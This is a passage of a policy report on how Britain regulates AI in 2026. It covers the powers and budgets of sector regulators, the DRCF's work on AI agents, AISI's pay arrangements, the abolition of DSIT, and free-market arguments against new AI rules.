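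Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the site is still breaking the rules, and cannot have it blocked merely for refusing to pay a fine. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's group director for online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), described these limits and suggested changing both. He also raised the idea of letting Ofcom order a company to act immediately in an urgent case, before Ofcom finishes investigating. Parliament could make these changes without creating a new regulator, and they would help against harmful AI services as well as ordinary websites.

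#### The ICO and Snap

In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had failed to properly assess the privacy risks that its My AI chatbot posed, particularly to children. The ICO warned that it might stop Snap from processing British users' data for the chatbot. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a ban or a fine.

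This outcome was reasonable because the threat of a ban made Snap do the work it should have done before launch, but by then My AI had been available for over a year. William Malcolm, who runs regulatory risk and innovation at the ICO, told the human rights committee that the regulator is most effective when it works with engineers at the start, though that depends on the engineers getting in touch.

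#### The FCA and the banks

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for doing too little with the powers they have, saying their "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public and the financial system to harm, according to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. The FCA prefers to apply its general rules on treating customers well, but the MPs found that this left banks unsure how those rules applied to AI. They wanted practical guidance by the end of the year and stress tests that include an AI-related shock.

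They also wanted ministers to use the "critical third parties" regime, which lets financial regulators oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud are among the likely first candidates, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. Few other powers let a British sector regulator oversee the suppliers of the firms it regulates. If a dozen banks assessed borrowers with the same model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once, and questioning each bank separately would be a poor way to find it. But the regime is for suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and a biased lending model might lead banks to reject thousands of applications unfairly without posing that threat.

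In October the FCA announced a plan to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner, as Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported. This could let a small team do much more. But if the FCA and a bank rely on the same model, the FCA's system may miss the mistakes that the bank's system makes.

### How regulators share the work

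Suppose a customer asks a personal AI agent to find cheaper car insurance. The agent passes her medical history to several websites, picks a policy that pays its developer a commission, and buys the wrong cover. The ICO could investigate the use of the medical data, the CMA the hidden commission, and the FCA the sale. Each would see only part of the problem, and the customer would probably not know which regulator to contact.

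The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) exists for problems like this. The CMA, ICO and Ofcom formed it in July 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. Its members build joint teams, share research and publish common positions, but the forum has no enforcement powers of its own. The EHRC and the medicines regulator MHRA are not members, although the forum once involved the EHRC in a project on fairness in AI.

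The forum has recently concentrated on agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from 30 October, set out how existing law applies to them. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other Cabinet ministers and the AI minister, explaining what they expect of companies that launch agents in Britain (DRCF, 2026). They said some companies had come to them early, but others had not been consistently open with all the relevant regulators. Before an agent is launched, the regulators can do little more than write letters.

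Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, thought the regulators had moved faster than ministers. In *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), he complained that nobody senior in government had published a position on AI agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. The regulators' letter is mainly about consumers, and a bad benefits claim can be much harder to put right than a bad purchase. He argued that if ministers wait, technology companies will set the rules to suit themselves.

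The other schemes for helping regulators are in mixed condition:

- **The central coordinating function.** Ministers built this team inside DSIT, which no longer exists. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinated AI regulation, so any remaining team is not filling the role that ministers promised.
- **The £10 million for regulators.** This was a fixed sum that ministers announced in February 2024, not a permanent budget.
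- **The Regulatory Innovation Office.** Labour set this up within DSIT in October 2024 to speed up decisions on new technologies. It was still funding work at the ICO in February 2026, but its position since DSIT's abolition is unclear.
- **Supervised trials.** In a "sandbox", a company develops or tests a product with a regulator's advice. The ICO was still running its own in February 2026 and wanted to expand it. The FCA and MHRA have also started schemes for testing AI. In October 2025 ministers proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which they could relax some rules for a trial, and they were still consulting on it early the next year.

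Malcolm told MPs and peers that companies sometimes complain about sandboxes because they want answers from every relevant regulator at once. A joint sandbox would help provide those answers. It is less clear that sandboxes look for harm to people's rights. When an MP asked about this, Malcolm talked mainly about making sandboxes faster and more effective.

### Growth and protection

Many regulators also have a duty under the Deregulation Act 2015 to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and ministers extended this duty to Ofcom in 2024. The FCA has a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the ICO to consider innovation and competition.

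These duties are fairly weak in law, because a regulator that has considered growth can still fine a company or take a product off the market. Malcolm saw no necessary conflict between the two aims, and often there is none. If a start-up learns before launch that its app breaks data protection law, it saves money and its customers keep their privacy. The aims conflict when protecting people means refusing a product or delaying it for months.

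The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers' reply to Clifford's recommendations, pushed regulators to promote growth. Ministers agreed that departments would stress safe AI innovation in their guidance to regulators, and would ask those with significant AI work to report publicly on how they had supported innovation. The plan included no similar request to report the harms they had prevented. A regulator can therefore report that it approved a new product quickly, but may have no place in the report for a dangerous product it quietly stopped.

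Ministers also committed to cutting the cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent, as Birtwistle told the human rights committee. In May 2026 a Lords committee criticised ministers for focusing on the cost of paperwork when businesses spend more on complying with the rules, according to FOW (2026). The committee wanted regulators to be held accountable for the speed and outcomes of their decisions. That is a better test than counting innovations, provided that the outcomes include harm.

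Critics often cite the CMA as an example of a regulator under political pressure. It had been one of the most active regulators on the large models that other companies build on. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive, and in March the CMA ended its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Birtwistle described both events as part of a pattern of deregulation.

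The CMA's legal reason for its decision was that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control, so there was no new merger to review. That explanation is plausible, and the order of events does not prove that ministers influenced the result. Still, the CMA took 15 months to decide that it could not investigate further, and ministers had just replaced its chair during a drive for growth. Replacing a chair in this way could affect a regulator's decisions without anyone giving an order.

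### Duties without money

Critics have complained since the policy began that ministers gave regulators more work without enough money. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, noticed soon after the 2023 white paper that most new spending was going to research and industrial projects. He thought these could be worthwhile, but not at the expense of the regulators who had to carry out the policy. In 2024 the Commons science committee's *Governance of AI* also said the approach's success would depend on regulators' powers, coordination and resources.

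The EHRC has the strongest complaint. Its chair, Stephenson, told the human rights committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She put the real-terms cut at 35 per cent. The £120 million that AISI received in the 2026 Budget is about seven times the EHRC's annual budget, though AISI may spend it over several years.

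In the 2025 plan, ministers promised that departments would talk to their regulators about future AI needs before that year's Spending Review. Stephenson said this "did not happen for us". Ofcom and the FCA are in a better position because they charge the companies they regulate, whereas the EHRC has no equivalent industry to charge and relies on a government grant. A regulator's capacity therefore depends partly on whether it can raise fees from industry.

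The shortage affects individual cases. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats courier who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces and that the courier could not have afforded to go to court alone. Uber Eats settled the claim in 2024, and he received compensation. A settlement sets no precedent, so the next courier may need the same help from a commission with less to spend.

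### Gaps between remits

More money would not help where no regulator is responsible. Birtwistle said this was the case in recruitment, employment and large parts of the public sector, including benefits and tax. Education regulators also have no explicit responsibility for the technology that schools use. Stephenson gave an example from the benefits system, where HM Revenue and Customs looked for people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases it identified, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had come home across the Irish land border, so the data did not show their return.

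Some fields have no specialist regulator to check how AI is used, though general equality and data protection law still applies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommended that ministers explain how their principles would work in these fields. It also suggested an AI ombudsman, who could help people with complaints and give regulators earlier warning of new harms. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (December 2024), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, called for a systematic study of gaps and overlaps. Such a study would be a cheap first step and would show ministers whether they needed to extend an existing remit or create a new one.

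Parliament deliberately left other gaps. Breeze explained that it had chosen not to give Ofcom power over false but legal content, except where it harms children. An AI-generated lie about a hospital closing might cause panic without breaking any rule Ofcom enforces. Many people would be uncomfortable with a state regulator deciding which legal statements were false, so ministers should not treat every gap as an oversight.

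The human rights committee heard from the regulators and still recommended a new AI regulator, with prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The gaps support part of that conclusion, but they do not show that one body should approve everything, because Parliament could give existing regulators the power to approve systems in their own fields. Medicine already has such a system for higher-risk devices. However, new approval powers would do little for recruitment until someone was responsible for it.

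### A shared pool of technical staff

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and found many regulators at an early stage of preparing for AI. In 2022 the institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* recommended a hub that would train regulators' staff, build shared tools, look for gaps between remits and lend out scarce specialists. Regulators would join voluntarily, and a politically independent institution would run the hub.

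A shared pool of experts is an economical way to provide rare skills. If 13 regulators each needed an expert in testing models for bias for six weeks a year, two people could do the combined 78 weeks of work. Without a pool, each regulator would have to hire someone it could not keep busy, pay a consultant, or go without. The pooled experts could also test a widely used model once and share the results with every regulator, so a small regulator would not have to repeat the FCA's work.

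Demand would be uneven, though. When a popular new agent launched, several regulators would want the same two people in the same week. The hub would need a rule for deciding whom to help first, and a voluntary scheme might well favour its largest contributors. The EHRC could join and still be served last. Central funding, with some staff time reserved for small regulators, would reduce that problem.

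Confidentiality rules could also stop experts in a shared pool from warning the regulator able to fix a problem. An expert who examined a bank's model for the FCA might learn something the ICO needed to know, but could not always pass it on lawfully. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted legal "information-sharing gateways" so that companies could not play one regulator off against another, according to Computer Weekly.

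The proposed host, an independent centre of excellence in AI, sounds a lot like the Alan Turing Institute, so the institute's researchers had an interest in the proposal. A centre's independence can also be fragile when the government provides much of its money. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and warned that its funding could depend on reform. A regulator that relied on the institute for experts might have wondered whether they would still be available the following year.

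A shared pool of experts would be useful for specialist testing, but each regulator would still need a few technical staff of its own. They would have to recognise when a complaint about a loan might involve an AI model, ask the pool the right question, and defend the answer if the company appeals. The pool would also not change the law. If its experts found that a popular recruitment tool was rejecting older applicants, there would still be no recruitment regulator to tell, so they would probably take the case to the EHRC.

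## The case for rebuilding Whitehall: people, pay and organisation

Government departments are as short of technical staff as the regulators are. Advocates of civil service reform think this matters more than the wording of any AI bill. Their strongest claim is that no AI rule will work until the civil service changes how it hires, pays, buys and makes decisions.

A law that makes AI developers report serious incidents within three days would go unused if the government failed at any stage of putting it into practice. Before the law takes effect, an official has to define "serious", which requires some knowledge of how AI agents fail. Once reports arrive, someone has to tell a harmless glitch from a near miss. If a developer would pay someone with that skill twice as much, the job may go to a generalist who will move on within a year or two. The team may need an AI model to sort the reports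 and find that nobody knows how to buy one. Then a minister has to act, perhaps after three departments have argued over which is responsible.

### Blair and Hague's 2023 plan

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, made an early version of the argument in *A New National Purpose* (2023). They complained that the government's advisers had missed both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its use in chatbots until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They added that the people who understood frontier AI mostly worked in private laboratories and were "definitely not in the Whitehall system".

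Ministers adopted some of their proposals quickly and ignored others.

| Proposal in June 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Foundation Model Taskforce should report directly to the prime minister | Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to Sunak and the technology secretary |
| Ministers should dissolve the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers | They closed it the same year |
| A national laboratory, Sentinel, should test AI and become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator | AISI does the testing, but neither regulator exists |
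| No 10 and DSIT should run a joint science and technology team, starting with AI | AI strategy moved to the prime minister's office in July 2026, when DSIT closed |
| An Advanced Procurement Agency should buy innovative technology | Ministers did not take this up |
| Britain should have an exascale supercomputer (a billion billion calculations a second) within a year | Labour cancelled the planned machine in 2024 and revived it in 2025 |

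The paper can't be credited with everything in the top half of the table, since Sunak had announced the taskforce before Blair and Hague published. But it is fairly clear that ministers made the changes that required an appointment or an announcement, and avoided the one that would have altered how departments buy things.

### The Tony Blair Institute's wider plan for the state

The Tony Blair Institute has since moved from AI policy to proposals for redesigning the whole state around AI. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) set out a new model of government with technology as its "driving force". *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026) argued that successful reformers have an organising principle as well as a list of policies. Attlee's was the welfare state, Thatcher's was market discipline, and New Labour's was a mixture of equity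 and performance.

By September Blair was urging governments to use AI in policy decisions and intelligence work. Politicians who failed to adapt would suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage", according to *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026).

Burnham's decision to put AI strategy and public sector adoption at the centre of government fits this programme but falls far short of redesigning the state. The institute also writes much more about using AI than about controlling the companies that make it, and some of its supporters would profit from wider use. It wrote the 2024 paper with Faculty, a company that sells AI services to government, and its largest donor is Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle. These interests are a reason to check the promised savings carefully, though they don't make the diagnosis wrong.

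### Re:State's plan for buying and using AI

*The Scaling State*, published on 5 October 2026 by the public service reform think tank Re:State, is the most practical of the plans. It contains 20 ideas for changing how Whitehall funds, buys, tests and accounts for technology. Accenture, a consultancy with large government contracts, supported the work. Accenture had agreed in January to buy Faculty, so it now has an interest in two of these plans.

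Some civil servants have started using AI without waiting for a strategy. In a 2025 Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30 per cent said they used AI at work. Of those, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided. This means about 18 per cent of all respondents were using AI that their employer may not know about.

Part of the reason is that departments find frontier AI hard to buy, as Hill (2026) explains in *Why we need a Scaling State*. The government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but none of the agreements gave departments a way to buy the companies' products. All three companies are missing from four of the main frameworks, the lists of approved suppliers through which government buys nearly all its technology. Government developers can reach some of the models through existing cloud contracts, but their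 commercial teams often aren't sure whether that counts as a new purchase. Meanwhile, the US government negotiated a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency, and Gemini for 47 cents.

The $1 price obviously doesn't cover the cost of running these products, and the companies presumably hope that agencies will come to depend on them and pay full price later. British officials have reason to hesitate over this, and Hill accepts that some of their concerns are reasonable. But while they hesitate, staff use AI through personal accounts, which is probably the worst outcome for security.

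Access to AI tools alone doesn't guarantee much of a productivity gain. In a trial with 20,000 officials in late 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. A trial at the Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, while the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence of a productivity gain. Hill concludes that the results depend on how a department introduces the tool. Some of the gap may also come from measurement, because people who like a new tool tend to overestimate the time it saves them.

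Re:State's main organisational idea is a "middle-out" team, which would sit inside a department and know its casework. The centre would fund the team and release more money as it showed results. The No 10 Innovation Fellowship already does something like this on a small scale. The idea responds to the failures of two familiar methods. When a central unit chooses projects for everyone, departments collect pilots that never grow. Giving every official a chatbot may make their day slightly easier without changing staffing or the service.

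Under the plan, ministers would also publish an annual Technology Statement, much as the chancellor presents a Budget, listing what they had promised and what they had delivered. An independent Office for Technology Assessment would provide outside scrutiny. The statement is the idea most directly relevant to regulation, because it would give MPs a regular date on which to ask why a promised AI law had not appeared. The plan was only two months old in early December, so it would be unfair to judge it on adoption yet.

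### Vacancies, contractors and turnover

The shortage of technical staff began well before ChatGPT. For about 50 years, departments have handed their computer systems to large contractors under long, expensive contracts. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How to build progressive public services with data science and artificial intelligence* describes how these contracts gradually stripped expertise out of government. A department that has outsourced its engineering finds it harder to judge whether the next contract is any good.

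The *State of Digital Government Review*, which DSIT published in January 2025, is the broadest official assessment of the results. It put public spending on digital technology at about £26 billion a year and the digital and data workforce at nearly 100,000 people. Departments that could not recruit often turned to contractors, who cost around three times as much as permanent staff. Only one in five of its survey respondents thought the funding model allowed them to invest in digital services and run them effectively.

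Other audits from about the same time point the same way:

- In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 70 per cent of government bodies said that a shortage of skills was a barrier to using AI.
- One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or had a temporary occupant in 2023–24, the audit office found.
- About half the posts in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024, according to the Commons Public Accounts Committee.

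The figure for cyber security looks the most worrying after the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, because unfilled posts leave fewer staff to fix security problems. These figures describe the pool from which government would have to recruit AI regulators and the people to write an AI bill, but they do not count those roles themselves.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, judged in January 2026 that ministers had not delivered on their promise to "rewire" the state and that the workforce problems of the past decade had continued. Departments were also running schemes to encourage staff to leave, and several had reportedly frozen recruitment. A freeze saves money, but unless departments make exceptions, it stops them hiring AI engineers as well as surplus administrators.

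In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called for more people with the right skills and for leaders who valued them. MPs also found that poor data on digital spending prevented the government from making informed decisions. They were scathing about the claimed £45 billion a year in savings from digitisation, a figure they thought demoralised civil servants and rewarded optimism over honesty.

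Turnover makes the shortage worse. A civil servant's pay depends mostly on grade and department, so officials who get better at their jobs usually have to leave them to earn noticeably more. In *Moving On* (2019), the Institute for Government estimated that excessive turnover cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. The estimate is old and the sum is small for an organisation of that size, but the loss of knowledge is harder to measure. An official who spends two years learning how one developer tests its models takes most of that knowledge to the next job.

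### How AISI got round the pay rules

When Hogarth became chair of the AI taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed just one full-time frontier AI researcher. By the end of October the team had about 150 years of combined research experience. Over those four months, ministers had given the team a great deal of freedom within the civil service's normal rules, which had not changed.

A 2010 law normally requires civil servants to be chosen on merit in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which polices this rule, allows exceptions such as temporary appointments and loans of staff from other organisations. The taskforce used this sort of flexibility to bring in academics, including Yarin Gal from Oxford. It also offered recruits access to unreleased models and a lot of computing power, which universities couldn't match.

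The other part of the solution was pay. AISI's job advertisements from 2024 and 2025 list a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance".

| AISI level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
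| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is worth more than the salary. The maximum is just below £150,000, the level at which public sector pay then normally needed a Treasury minister's approval, which is probably not a coincidence. Staff also get a generous pension, with an employer contribution of almost 29 per cent of base salary.

AISI has narrowed the pay gap with frontier developers, but they can still pay far more. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs in London at well over £200,000 a year before any shares. AISI therefore relies on people who will accept less money for public service, interesting work or a few years of unusual experience. Such people include Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who came from OpenAI.

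Whether the rest of government can copy this depends on how many people need the allowance. At an average of £50,000 each, allowances for 100 AISI specialists would cost £5 million a year. Allowances for five specialists at each of the 13 or so regulators with an AI remit would add £3.25 million. Either sum is tiny compared with AISI's share of the 2026 Budget. Extending the allowance to all 100,000 public-sector digital and data staff would cost £5 billion a year, which no chancellor would approve.

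Any line between those extremes will annoy the people just below it. *The Re:View 16 October 2026* (Kaye, 2026) reports that the Public and Commercial Services Union, which represents roughly 170,000 civil servants, was preparing a strike ballot in October over demands that included a 10 per cent rise and a minimum wage of £18 an hour. A full-time official on £18 an hour would earn about £34,600 a year, less than half of AISI's highest allowance. Ministers can defend that gap for someone who could otherwise work at OpenAI, but would find it much harder to defend for a good database engineer whose outside offer is £10,000 higher, even though the benefits system may depend more on the engineer.

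Other parts of government would also struggle to offer work as attractive as AISI's. A researcher at AISI can examine a model months before the public does. A similarly talented person in a benefits office might spend those months persuading a supplier to release data from a 30-year-old system. Higher pay would help that office recruit, but many people would still leave if nobody let them fix anything.

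### The abolition of DSIT

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. The department was less than three and a half years old. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) justified the decision by saying that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" and belong wherever they can have the most effect.

DSIT's work went to three places:

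- AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.
- Science and innovation joined the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

This gives AI strategy the authority of the prime minister's office, but it separates the unit that tells departments to adopt AI from the Government Digital Service, whose engineers do much of the building. It also means that responsibility for online safety, under which Ofcom is investigating the Grok chatbot, is in a different department from AISI.

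Ingham (2026) reported in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* that the technology industry objected before the decision was official. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 set out both sides in *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Companies had liked dealing with a single department and expected at least a year of distraction. Universities feared that a business department would protect short-term spending at the expense of research. Greg Clark, a former science minister, supported the merger because he thought DSIT had concentrated too much on AI and neglected the research needs of other industries. The Russell Group of leading universities also saw advantages in the new arrangement.

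Governments have repeatedly moved science policy between departments, perhaps because each move had a reasonable explanation. It went to a trade department in 1995, to new departments in 2007, 2009 and 2016, to DSIT in 2023, and back to a business department in 2026.

The direct cost is modest. The same article cites an Institute for Government estimate of about £15 million up front for a new or medium-sized merged department, with much larger losses in productivity. The £15 million is about 0.1 per cent of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget for 2025–26, but the National Audit Office calculated in 2010 that reorganisations across government had been costing around £200 million a year. The Cabinet Office did not give a cost for the 2026 changes when it announced them.

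Lost time is a bigger worry for AI policy. According to the same account, the business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016 took two years to start working normally. AISI seems to have escaped the worst of the disruption. It kept testing new models through the autumn, and its directors wrote directly to the prime minister in November. The officials who would draft a frontier AI bill had more to reorganise than AISI did, and fewer people would notice if they fell behind.

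### The AI Taskforce and the Cabinet committee

Lord Vallance, the science minister, left the government when DSIT closed. Four days after becoming prime minister, Burnham brought him back to chair a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) compared the taskforce with the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which Vallance helped to create as chief scientific adviser and which the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired.

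The comparison with the Vaccines Taskforce is flattering to the AI Taskforce, whose success will be harder to judge. The Vaccines Taskforce had to obtain working vaccines as quickly as possible, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. Britain gave its first approved dose in December 2020. The AI Taskforce has to transform public services, spread growth across the country and direct the government's AI strategy. After years of hard work on all three, people could still disagree about whether it had succeeded.

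Its chain of command is more complicated too. The taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan, who leads it as minister and attends Cabinet. Vallance reports separately to Burnham. Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, manages the staff as director general, a post described in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). They all work in an office that also houses the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. Some of this is normal, because ministers and officials have different jobs, but only the prime minister could settle a disagreement between Vallance and Narayan about, say, compulsory testing.

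Leung is the clearest link between the taskforce and AISI. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her double role should help AISI's warnings reach the people promoting AI across government. The arrangement is also awkward, because one office now both encourages departments to use frontier models and employs the scientists who look for dangers in them. If those scientists found a popular model unsafe, the finding could embarrass the taskforce's programme.

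On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced the third piece of the new structure, a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. Its job is to pursue the benefits of AI "while managing it safely". Cabinet committee decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle whether policy should follow the business secretary's opposition to mandatory testing or the wider powers in the cyber bill. It would also take up the prime minister's time, which is scarce and tends to disappear in a crisis.

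On the same day, Kendall, the last secretary of state at DSIT, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if it was a top priority for government. "This has not been the case so far," she added. She had run the responsible department for most of the previous year, so she was either admitting a failing of her own or criticising her colleagues.

### Hyperactive incrementalism

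In 2026 a paper in *The Political Quarterly* described British AI policy as "hyperactive incrementalism", meaning that ministers are constantly busy but very little changes. Political scientists had earlier used the phrase about regional policy, where governments launched one scheme after another but left the underlying system of government much as it was.

Critics can point to AISI's own history. It changed its name three times in its first two years, and then moved department. Ministers have set up a series of coordinating bodies around it, but have still not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024.

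Reformers have made similar complaints about incremental change for years. Blair and Hague wrote in 2023 that "incrementalism will not be enough". In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), a Policy Exchange report that Hague backed, de Minckwitz warned that incrementalism was "no longer enough".

Yet small steps also produced AISI, Britain's best asset in this field. It grew from a small team with temporary arrangements into one of the strongest public testing organisations in the world, and it continued its work after being renamed. Small steps are also a sensible way to govern a technology that nobody can predict, provided that ministers measure the results of each step and learn from them before taking the next. The "hyperactive" part of the charge is therefore more damaging than the "incrementalism". The Commons science committee found that the government's roadmap for digital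 reform lacked overall measures of success, so ministers would struggle to tell which of their many initiatives deserved to continue.

### Using AI and regulating it

Most of these plans aim to make government better at using AI. Peter Makeham, a former director general in two departments, argues that AI's "true power" in government depends on fundamentally changing how the centre works. He may well be right, but a state that uses AI well could still be unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

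Using AI in government and regulating it both require people who understand the technology, but the other skills involved differ more than the reformers tend to admit. Getting 20,000 officials to use an AI assistant well takes training, a good contract and a willingness to redesign old procedures. Investigating the assistant's developer takes people who can devise a test the company didn't expect, spot what is missing from its documents and defend their conclusions before a judge.

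Using AI can weaken a government's position as a regulator. The science committee named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the few suppliers on which the public sector depends, and found ministers "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. Running the benefits system on one company's model would create the same problem as the biosecurity laboratory's credits, on a much larger scale. Re:State's proposals for buying AI would need to make switching suppliers easy, or faster adoption would reduce the government's bargaining power.

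Using AI in government and regulating it require some of the same skills. Officials who use models every day learn how they fail, as the teams in the autumn's code-scanning pilots did. Regulators and departments compete for the same engineers under similar pay constraints, so a fair pay system for scarce specialists would help both.

AISI is strong evidence that the state can build technical capacity before Whitehall is reformed. Ministers built it in months, within the existing civil service, by making exceptions for a small number of people. They could do the same for a frontier regulator, whose staff might number in the low hundreds. Nearly every government since the 1960s has promised civil service reform, so a minister who made it a condition of regulating AI could wait a very long time.

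The reformers are right about jobs that involve the whole state, where exceptions work much less well. AISI can warn that a new model is good at breaking into badly defended networks, but it can't replace an old server in a benefits office or fill a vacant security post there.

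## The case against new institutions and wider powers

Ministers could probably staff a frontier regulator without first reforming the civil service, but that doesn't mean they should. Free-market sceptics think new AI bodies would raise costs, duplicate the work of existing regulators and keep growing. Critics of corporate influence fear that AI companies would get a publicly funded testing service and a regulator that shares their views.

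### The free-market case

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, made the case most bluntly in *If the UK wants AI Action*, its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The institute wanted the government to get out of the way, and listed six measures that ministers could take "without spending a penny". One was to start building ten nuclear power stations. Hinkley Point C alone is costing more than £30 billion, so the list shows the institute's priorities but is not a reliable guide to what the measures would cost the government.

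Two of the measures would directly change the law on AI. The institute wanted to repeal the Online Safety Act, arguing that nobody would develop AI in a country where they could be sued or arrested over what their AI wrote. It also wanted to shield companies that host or distribute language models from legal claims. This proposal was based on Section 230, an American law from 1996 that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. The institute expected companies to host their models in the United States if Britain didn't offer the same protection.

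American hosts may well lack the protection the institute has in mind. US courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model writes, and the two politicians who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not. Britain could therefore protect AI companies more than the US does. If a chatbot told a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller, that user might have nobody to sue.

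Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, made a milder case in July 2026, warning against regulating "to the point where the companies don't even come here" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). But British start-ups had just raised $17 billion in half a year, including a record $12.6 billion for AI companies, so the Online Safety Act had not scared investors away. Britain had no frontier AI law, so those figures can't show what effect one would have. Badenoch also complained that industrial energy cost four times as much as in the US. Blocking an AI bill won't attract data centres if energy prices are what keep them away.

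Her party is less hostile to AI rules than this suggests. In February 2026 its shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should record new kinds of failure in autonomous systems, even where someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). Ministers said they would consider near-miss reporting eight months later. The Conservative peer Holmes thinks the wait-and-see approach is itself wasting Britain's economic opportunity. A Conservative frontbencher in the Lords, however, told peers that AI standards were "either internationally observed and accepted or pointless", as Parallel Parliament records. The Labour business secretary, Reynolds, takes a similar position, and also warned in December that Britain could lose access to new models if it passed its own law (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is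 ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### Who pays for compliance

Regulation is a much heavier burden for small firms than for large ones. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. At that ratio, if a medium-sized firm with 100 staff spent 100 hours a month on compliance, a firm with five staff would spend 90.

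That survey covers regulation in general. In 2021, before anyone had to comply with the EU's AI Act, a study for the European Commission forecast that the Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Having the system checked would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 per cent of its value. But a company that had to set up a quality management system from scratch would pay a further €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with one product might give up, because it couldn't spread that cost over hundreds of products as Google could.

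Data protection offers better evidence because researchers could observe the effects. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg were tracking more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained share, although many people had hoped the law would restrain the technology giants. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

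The obvious reply is to regulate only the largest developers. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that frontier rules would put the burden on large foreign developers and spare British start-ups. It adds that firms could then build on frontier models without worrying about safety. That is too optimistic, because a start-up that turns a well-tested model into a medical app still has to show that the app works.

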